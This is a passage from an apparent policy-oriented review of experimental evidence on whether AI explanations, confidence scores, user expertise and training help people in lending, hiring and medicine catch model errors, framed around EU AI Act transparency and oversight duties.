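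Information overload is the most likely reason. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. Those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw the weights in the first two experiments. In the last experiment, a warning that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

These experiments compared a visible simple model with a hidden simple model. A hidden linear regression is regular enough that people can learn to predict its outputs from ten examples, which may not be true of a neural network. Bell and colleagues came closer to the real choice between simple and complex models. They compared a decision tree and a linear regression with a random forest, shown with or without SHAP explanations. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task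 and 168 from the property industry for the housing task. Each participant saw one of the simple models and one version of the random forest, predicted an output from each and named its most important input.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between the readable models and the black boxes, though participants found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw the decision tree wrongly assumed the input at the top was the most important, although the instructions included the correct ranking. About a third of responses indicated confusion, and confused participants generally did worse at predicting outputs.

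This result is weaker evidence than the apartment experiments. Each person made only one prediction per model, some misunderstood the question about the most important input, and the survey took about ten minutes. Finding no difference under those conditions doesn't show that the models are equally understandable. The study also didn't test whether participants could spot wrong outputs.

A later experiment supports only part of the earlier findings. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants tried to identify the more accurate of two models and did best with explanations from the simplest method, a linear regression. The number of inputs made no detectable difference, unlike in the apartment experiments, though the task was also different.

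None of these experiments involved specialists with weeks to examine a model. A bank's validation team would probably notice a weight of $350,000 per bathroom. It could also program a warning for unusual apartments, the kind of help that benefited the participants most. Readable models may therefore help the organisation more than the employee who handles each case.

### Where a readable model is available

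*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes several kinds of readable model that are accurate enough for lending, and the bank can compare one with a pre-trained black box on its own past loans. If the black box would correctly classify 200 more of every 10,000 applicants, the bank can weigh that gain against the ability to check every score. Article 13 doesn't require providers to make such a comparison, but Rudin's milder rule would.

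This option is only partly available to the hospital. A network that matches image regions to earlier cases would give the radiologist something to check, but good results on bird images don't show that it would be accurate on fractures. The hospital would need to test it with its own doctors and X-rays before giving up a more accurate model.

No model that a person can read does the same work with free text as a language model. The ten-person firm could instead ask applicants to fill in a form and award points for experience and qualifications. The owner would understand why each applicant ranked where they did, but the points would miss a candidate whose best evidence is in the covering letter.

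## Do explanations help people rely on a system only when it is right?

In tests on thousands of people, explanations made users slightly more accurate on average, but mostly because they followed the system more often. There is much less evidence that seeing a reason beside each output helps people, such as loan officers or doctors, notice the system's mistakes.

### How researchers count mistakes

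In a typical experiment, one group of participants makes decisions alone, a second also sees an AI system's output, and a third sees the output with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and include cases where the system is wrong, so they can count separately how often people accept a wrong output (overreliance) and how often they override a right one (wrongful rejection).

The separate counts matter because average accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose a system checks 100 X-rays for fractures and classifies 80 of them correctly.

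| | Doctors alone | With the output | With the output and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | – | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | – | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 65 | 70 | 79 |

The explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, but the doctors catch three fewer of the system's mistakes. They would have got 80 right by copying every output.

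For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy is

$$aF+(1-a)O$$

where $a$ is the share of outputs that are right, $F$ is the share of right outputs that people follow and $O$ is the share of wrong outputs that they override. If an explanation simply makes people agree with the system more often, $F$ rises and $O$ falls by the same amount, $\delta$. Accuracy then changes by $(2a-1)\delta$, which is a gain whenever the system is right more than half the time. In the example, $\delta$ is 15 percentage points and accuracy rises by 9, although the doctors have become no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

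A hospital might welcome that gain, but the doctors are now worse at catching the system's errors, which matters if the hospital employs them to do that, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages.

### Average accuracy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference.

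Whether the person or the AI system was better at the task mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people working with the system reached 69%, still below the system alone. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and reached 90% with the system. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system.

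That analysis compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolated the effect of explanations by including only studies that randomly assigned people to see a system's output with or without an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by g = 0.09. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Feature attributions did slightly better than counterfactuals or examples, but the differences between the three could be due to chance.

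An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is tiny. In a recent experiment on used-car prices, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so the same effect there would mean about one extra correct decision in 100. Haag measured only accuracy, so the analysis can't show whether people caught more errors.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It is a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents update as new studies appear. Compared with working alone, people gained more from systems that gave explanations than from those that did not (p = 0.002). The researchers call this finding exploratory because systems that give explanations may also differ in other ways. Explanations could also produce this result merely by making people follow a good system more often.

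### When the system is wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly used systems far more accurate than the participants. In the apartment-price experiments, for instance, people's average error fell from $331,000 to $232,000 with the model's help, but the model's own average error was $200,000. People have little chance to correct such a model, so Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate.

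In one study, 1,626 crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Everyone with AI help saw how confident the system was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. For test questions, it was a short argument adapted from a preparation book.

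On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the system's output and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. This was because explanations had two effects that roughly cancelled out. They often made people more accurate when the system was right, but made them less accurate on beer reviews and test questions when it was wrong.

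Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial that tested clinicians with a deliberately biased model (described in Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, University of Michigan). In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with heat maps of the X-rays.

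The biased models relied on irrelevant facts. One gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy.

Some of the heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia. Such a map shows which part of the image the model used, but to benefit from it, a doctor would still have to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was using it to estimate age, and conclude that the diagnosis was unreliable.

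The used-car experiment separates the two kinds of mistake in more detail. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. A language model had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. The overall assessment was right for 75% of the cars. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

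| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall advice and an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall advice and the two separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| All three assessments, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 67% |

With the fullest display, people followed correct advice about ten percentage points more often than with the plainest, and overrode wrong advice about eight points less often. These changes are close to what the formula gives if people simply agree with the system more often. Every group would have done better by always following the system's advice.

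It is unclear whether the explanations made people miss more errors. Averaged over both kinds of display, people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The separate assessments had a larger effect, lowering the share from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). Participants followed the system more when the photographs and specifications agreed, but didn't become more careful when they conflicted.

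Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the system was right equally often in both situations. Agreement between two sources may well be a good sign in ordinary use, and nobody told the participants that it wasn't one in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to agreement without checking whether it makes the system more likely to be right, but it doesn't show that responding to agreement is usually a mistake.

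### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners agreed with other people's explanations even when these were wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered a question alone, then saw the system's answer, and then its explanation. The explanation barely changed their accuracy, which went from 49.8% to 48.8%, but it made them significantly more confident.

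Another possible reason is that checking takes effort. Accepting an explanation is quick, whereas testing it against an X-ray can take as long as reading the image from scratch. If effort were the only obstacle, better incentives should help. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus to people who got more than 90% of the reviews right, which nobody could do by copying a system that was right on 84%, but explanations still didn't improve overall accuracy. Extra time may not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people slower but no more accurate.

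People may also accept explanations that support what they already believe. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will find a highlighted patch on the lung convincing, and may look harder for faults if the patch contradicts the diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) examined 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the system's competence. Three of them still reported overreliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. There is less evidence for this mechanism, because researchers can only test it by recording what people believed before they saw the output. Haag notes that some researchers expect the opposite, because an explanation might make people reconsider their first guess.

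*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify that the output is correct, so telling people how the system reached its answer is not enough. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Fok and Weld had both worked on the experiments with reviews, and their theory is partly an attempt to explain their own results.

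The book-review task fits this account. It was the only task on which explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was wrong, by about 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most of the system's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants could see for themselves that it was wrong. However, Bansal and colleagues proposed this account after seeing the results, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

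If Fok is right, an explanation's value depends on what the deployer can check. If a mark on an X-ray points to a hairline crack, the doctor can see whether the crack is there. A loan officer can't use a list of the factors behind a credit score to check the score in the same way, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. The officer can still check the inputs, so an explanation could help staff catch errors in the data even if it didn't help them catch the model's errors.

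### Showing uncertainty

A confidence score bears more directly than an explanation on whether to trust an output. Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews in half by how confident the system was. Seven of the system's eight mistakes were in the less confident half.

A participant could use the system's confidence to divide the work. If they accepted its answers on the 25 reviews where it was more confident, they would get 24 right. If they judged the other 25 unaided with 85% accuracy, they would get about 21 more right, for a total of 90%. That is better than the system's 84%, though people might do worse than 85% on reviews that the system found hard.

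This works only if the confidence scores are reliable. The system's original scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often it was right, and the researchers had to correct them. Even corrected scores can mislead if they are accurate only on average. For example, a system that reads X-rays may be right on 90% of the images it scores at 90% confidence, but on far fewer of those that show small children.

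It is less clear how much confidence scores improve decisions in practice. In the experiments with reviews, everyone who had AI help saw the scores, so the results can't isolate their effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from the scores across the 106 experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis.

### Committing first and seeing both sides

Some interfaces make people work before they can accept an output, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier work found that it reduces overreliance but demands more effort. In the apartment experiments, participants who made their own estimates before seeing the model were also better at correcting its mistakes.

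Answering before seeing the system's output doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, all the participants answered first, but their final answers were right only about half the time. They rejected too much good advice, even though they knew the system had been right on about 76% of past cases. The study had no group that saw the output immediately, so it's unclear whether answering first helped or hurt. A hospital would also have to pay for the time doctors spend reading each image before they see the system's result.

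An interface can instead present evidence for and against an answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words supporting each of two possible answers, and found no significant difference in people's accuracy compared with highlighting only the words that supported the system's answer. They also tried showing both sides only when the system was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, as intended, but doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

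These displays still included the system's recommendation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies with clinicians, describes two small studies that changed the procedure more. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of the standard single prediction, which improved their accuracy and made their trust more appropriate. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

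Comparing cases may work because it forces the clinician to weigh alternatives. But a gain of two percentage points among 16 people is weak evidence, so a hospital should repeat the test with its own staff before relying on it.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments are weak evidence about real work. A crowd worker who spends 13 minutes judging beer reviews lacks a radiologist's training and responsibility for the result. The explanations are also often poor. Participants in an early trial of the beer task complained that the highlights made no sense.

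Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, add that most participants never get a chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Only ten studies told participants which of their answers were right.

When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the system than the person or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30), but the interval for this estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so some other feature of the studies that gave feedback may explain the difference. The pattern persisted when Berger and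 colleagues controlled for each of the other characteristics in the original analysis separately.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants received feedback after every review, but explanations still gave them no advantage over confidence scores. Accuracy did not significantly improve even with better explanations, in which one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. Feedback and good explanations may be necessary, but they were not enough in this experiment.

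*Knowing (Not) to Know* gives the defenders stronger support. It reports two experiments in which domain experts made repeated predictions, could delegate each one to an AI system, and could earn more by performing well. Those who received an explanation of the system's overall logic before starting judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. This kind of explanation was closer to training than to a reason attached to each output.

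### Tests with clinicians

Studies of doctors at work are the best test of the claim that laboratory tasks are to blame. Among the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 explicitly measured trust, and explanations increased it in 24. Only six explicitly examined safety, for example by including cases the system got wrong. Two of these had good results, two had bad results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both good results came from the small studies with contrasting evidence and similar cases.

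Larger studies offer little evidence that heat maps help. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the system's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the heat maps prompted were wrong. In another, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributions reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. Researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't account for the result.

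Training and responsibility don't generally remove overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Even among the most experienced, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to below 50% when the suggestion was wrong. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians accepted 86% of explained predictions on average, including wrong ones. The wrong predictions tended to concern harder cases, which may partly explain why the clinicians accepted them.

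Other clinical results are better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But a study can also get a good result by leaving out the system's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as the paper acknowledges. More agreement with the advice could therefore only improve accuracy, and the study couldn't detect overreliance.

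Very few researchers have tested explanations on real patients. Ud Din and colleagues found four such studies, and the two they compare most directly had different results. In an emergency department, 45 doctors received predictions with heat maps for chest X-rays during routine work and didn't change their diagnoses. In the other study, diagnosis improved significantly at three medical centres. The specialties and the explanations differed, so a hospital can't assume either result would apply to its own X-ray reader.

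The hospital could find out by using old X-rays in training sessions, including some that the system had misread, and telling doctors afterwards which answers were right. This would measure how many of the system's errors the doctors catch and give them the feedback that most experiments lack. A bank could do this only with past applicants it lent to, because it can't know whether the others would have repaid.

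## How far does the deployer's expertise change the result?

The second half of the objection to Article 13 assumes that skilled staff can use an AI system's output appropriately and unskilled staff can't. The relevant skill could be technical expertise, like that of a bank's statistician who has never interviewed a borrower, or domain expertise, like that of a radiologist who has never trained a model. Either kind could help people understand a system, catch its errors or merely feel more confident. In experiments, technical expertise has mostly helped people read explanations, while domain expertise has helped them catch errors, though far from reliably.

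### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults in a model. They planted six common problems in American census data on who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the data and either an additive model, using its curves, or a boosted-tree model, using SHAP charts.

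The eleven participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four noticed that something was wrong with the ages. Another saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

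Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in a single-case explanation represented, and about half did not understand them at all. Some participants saw charts with shuffled labels, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the faulty models favourably for deployment.

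People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the models, which was the right reaction to faulty data. These analyses were exploratory, and there were exceptions. A participant with four years' experience saw nothing wrong in the shuffled charts, while one with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which suggests that readable models have advantages even for specialists.

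The study is most relevant to a deployer's purchasing or validation team, because the participants were looking for faults in a model and its data. It didn't test whether they could recognize a wrong output for an individual applicant.

### Numbers that nobody explained

People with and without technical training can over-trust the same explanation for different reasons. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 crowd workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a boulder field and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but described them differently. One gave reasons in plain English, one only announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

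The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was. Nobody told the participants this, and they couldn't have learned from the numbers why one move was better than another. The students still thought this robot was more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, though they found it harder to understand. Many assumed that the numbers came from a sound method and would help them debug the robot if it failed. A few guessed correctly what the numbers meant. Some crowd workers also thought the robot was intelligent, but their reason was that they couldn't understand it.

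Overall, the students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice the crowd workers' odds. But Ehsan and colleagues asked only for impressions, so the experiment doesn't show that the students would have made worse decisions. Students halfway through a degree may also be more easily impressed by numbers than a bank's senior statistician.

There is little evidence on whether technical knowledge improves decisions about individual cases. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Of the two that related knowledge of AI to performance, one found no effect and the other found that clinicians who knew more did worse.

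### Specialists and other doctors

Far more researchers have compared people with different levels of domain expertise, nearly always in medicine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers attributed some to an AI system.

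| | Rejected both wrong suggestions | Followed both |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 28% |
| Other doctors | 17% | 42% |

The remaining doctors caught one of the two wrong suggestions. Radiologists therefore caught about half of the wrong suggestions, and the other doctors about 38%. The radiologists' advantage is real, but whether the advice was right mattered much more, since wrong advice lowered accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points in both groups.

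Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some individuals are much easier to mislead than others, but each person saw only two wrong suggestions, which is too few to establish that. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each one, a quarter would catch both and a quarter would catch neither, which is close to what happened.

The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but they followed it just as often. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who say they distrust a system will check its output more carefully.

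The same team later tested whether arrows marking the relevant part of the image would help (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and by 3.4 points among 106 radiologists, though the radiologists' gain could be due to chance. The two gains are too similar to establish that non-specialists benefit more, and many radiologists were already too accurate to improve much. The non-radiologists were right 87% of the time when they had arrows and advice labelled as coming from AI, compared with 88% for radiologists who had no arrows and thought the advice came from a colleague.

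All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the experiment, like the study of strep throat screening, couldn't detect overreliance. That makes the result less encouraging than it sounds for a rural hospital with no radiologist at night.

The mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* shows that observing staff only when the system is right can be misleading. Its 27 radiologists had three levels of experience.

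| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good suggestions, the least experienced radiologists did almost as well as the most experienced. The difference in skill became obvious only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that audited only ordinary, correctly read cases might conclude that junior staff could safely replace senior ones.

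Smaller studies also find that experience protects people from being misled by AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students were the most likely to be misled. The tendency weakened with experience and disappeared among doctors with at least eleven years of it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced radiology trainees had about a tenth of the odds of following a misleading estimate, compared with less advanced trainees. That study had only 20 participants, who read written descriptions instead of images.

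Inexperienced staff often also have the most to gain from correct output. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. But experienced doctors can gain a lot too: in the paper's own data on collapsed lungs, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

The 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed had mixed results on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI. In nine, AI improved the performance of both groups by similar amounts, while non-experts gained more in six and experts gained more in two. Researchers defined expertise differently in each study, often by years of experience or level of training. Only two of the studies took place in real clinical settings.

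Specialists may not even be better at the task than non-specialists. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted how patients would respond to treatment, first alone and then with a model and SHAP explanations. The share of positive cases they identified rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. The specialists did worse both times, though with ten doctors in each group that may be chance.

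An operator's skill can also matter before a system produces any output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound machine that had AI support. The system was 40% accurate with one operator's scans and 100% accurate with another's, because the angle, pressure and focus of the probe can change the image the model receives. With five patients, that difference is only three cases, so luck may explain much of it. Still, an explanation of the output would help an operator who had supplied a poor image only if it showed that the image was the problem.

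There is much less evidence outside medicine. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on assessing tutoring, paid online participants gave wrong answers to 75.5% of the questions the AI system got wrong, compared with 66.0% for the other group. Comparable experiments with loan officers or benefits caseworkers are hard to find. A loan officer has no image to check a prediction against, so twenty years in lending may protect less against a wrong credit score than twenty years in radiology does against a wrong reading.

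### Can more skill make use worse?

Experts could lose some of the benefit of a good system by trusting themselves too much. Ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review compared how often experts and non-experts agreed with a system. Experts agreed less often in five of them, and the other five found no clear relationship. Even an expert who catches most of a system's errors can do worse than the system alone. For example, if a system reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, a confident radiologist might correct 6 of its 10 errors but also override 14 of its correct readings, leaving only 82 correct.

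The ear-infection study found no sign of this problem. Its most experienced doctors were the least likely to be misled by the system, and less likely than students to stick to their own wrong diagnosis when the system was right. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts were also less likely than others to follow incorrect advice.

Explanations may be riskier for experts than the advice itself. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which experts who found explanations useful performed worse. In another, explanations helped experts when the system was uncertain but didn't help non-experts. Perhaps this is because experts can connect an explanation to what they know, which helps if the connection is sound but makes a wrong answer more convincing if it isn't.

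People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need help. In Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment, radiologists felt more confident in their diagnosis when they thought the advice came from AI, but they were not significantly more accurate. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right 62.5% of the time when the system was right and 40% when it was wrong, yet their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju designed an experiment around the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their skill. When the AI Act requires a deployer to assign competent staff to oversee a system, asking for volunteers who feel competent would be a bad way to choose them.

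The evidence is fairly consistent that domain experience helps people catch errors, and only a few isolated findings suggest that more skill makes use worse. The objection that users' skill matters is therefore correct, but it would be wrong to assume that some ordinary level of skill makes people safe. A provider whose instructions restrict an AI X-ray reader to qualified radiologists has reduced the risk of overreliance, but going by the 2021 figures, those radiologists would still follow about half of the wrong advice.

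### Does training help?

If inexperienced staff are the most vulnerable, training them is the obvious remedy, but few studies compare trained and untrained people directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The trial is partly relevant, but it can't settle whether training helps because all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

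Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it would average about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, around 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The course didn't fully protect them from its errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done worse.

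*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a possible addition to such a course. It recruited 72 AI-trained physicians and again put errors into three of six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each case. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models.

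The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that a warning about the case at hand can help people who already know that the system sometimes makes mistakes. The trial did not separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure, but there is reason to doubt that the benchmark figure produced most of the gain. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system.

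A deployer's training can also go out of date or fail to fit their cases. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that feedback on a model's performance with one dataset becomes unreliable when new cases differ from that data, so what a doctor learns about the model from practising on one group of patients may be wrong for another.

Neither trial with physicians shows how long the benefits of training last. Daily use might reinforce or undo them. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and the radiologists then followed many wrong ones. A loan officer or doctor using a good system will see much longer runs of correct outputs. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, so an occasional visible error may not restore their caution.

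Practice on old cases, including some the system got wrong, might restore it, and Gaube and colleagues propose a library of such cases. A hospital could repeat the exercise every year to check whether the effect had faded. But someone first has to find out where the system performs poorly on that hospital's patients.

### Which organisations can test a system?

Many hospitals don't test the predictive AI they use. By 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, up from 66% the year before, according to a brief from ASTP, the government's health-technology office. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of hospitals in a study by Nong and colleagues (2025) used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

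The 39% of hospitals in those figures were not necessarily taking serious risks. McDill (2025) notes in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that some of the models automate billing or schedule appointments, where an untested model may do little harm. But the survey also covered models that identify high-risk patients, and a hospital could report a test without having tested thoroughly.

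According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger groups or had developed their own models. Those using a model from their records supplier tested less often. For the purposes of Article 13, this pattern is backwards, because hospitals that buy a model need a test more than those that built their own and already know a good deal about it. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models.

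Lack of technical capacity is only one possible reason that hospitals don't test AI. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the researchers suggested, including cost, underestimating the potential harm, having no financial incentive and believing that testing isn't required. A hospital with excellent statisticians might still skip testing for any of these reasons.

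Comparable figures for small firms and public agencies are scarce. The hospital data suggest that small firms would do worse, since they have less money and usually buy their systems. Public bodies vary more. A national tax authority can afford statisticians, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal officials reportedly couldn't access the inputs of the algorithm they were using. Size and skill help a deployer little if its contract or software leaves it unable to test the system.

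Small firms also have too few cases to measure a system's accuracy precisely, and expertise can't fix that. If a bank checks 3,000 past loans and its scoring system classified 2,700 of them correctly, the observed accuracy is 90%, and the true accuracy on similar loans is probably between 89% and 91%. If a ten-person firm follows up 30 people it hired with a ranking tool and the tool judged 27 of them correctly, the observed accuracy is also 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. At three hires a year, the firm would need ten years to collect those 30 cases, and the provider would have replaced the model long before then.

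The objection is therefore stronger for organisations than for individuals. Radiologists catch more errors than other doctors, but both groups catch some and miss many. A large bank can measure how well a system works on its own customers, whereas the owner of a small firm can't, even with a degree in statistics. The owner has to rely on somebody else's tests, and on the provider to describe them honestly and clearly enough to show whether they apply to a firm like theirs.

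## Can written instructions and test results do the work instead?

Some people think good written information would be enough for every deployer, including those that could test a system themselves. On this view, a hospital doesn't need to know why a system gave an output if it knows how often the system is wrong, for which patients and under what conditions. Doctors already prescribe lithium this way, knowing its effects and risks without fully understanding how it works.

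Written instructions and test results avoid most of the problems with post-hoc explanations. Testers find error rates by comparing outputs with the right answers, which works for a neural network as well as for a scorecard. Staff also need little technical expertise, because they can follow an instruction such as "read every young child's X-ray yourself" without knowing what a neural network is. But this approach works only if someone has tested the system on cases like the deployer's and the staff draw the right conclusions from the results.

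### A model card for the X-ray reader

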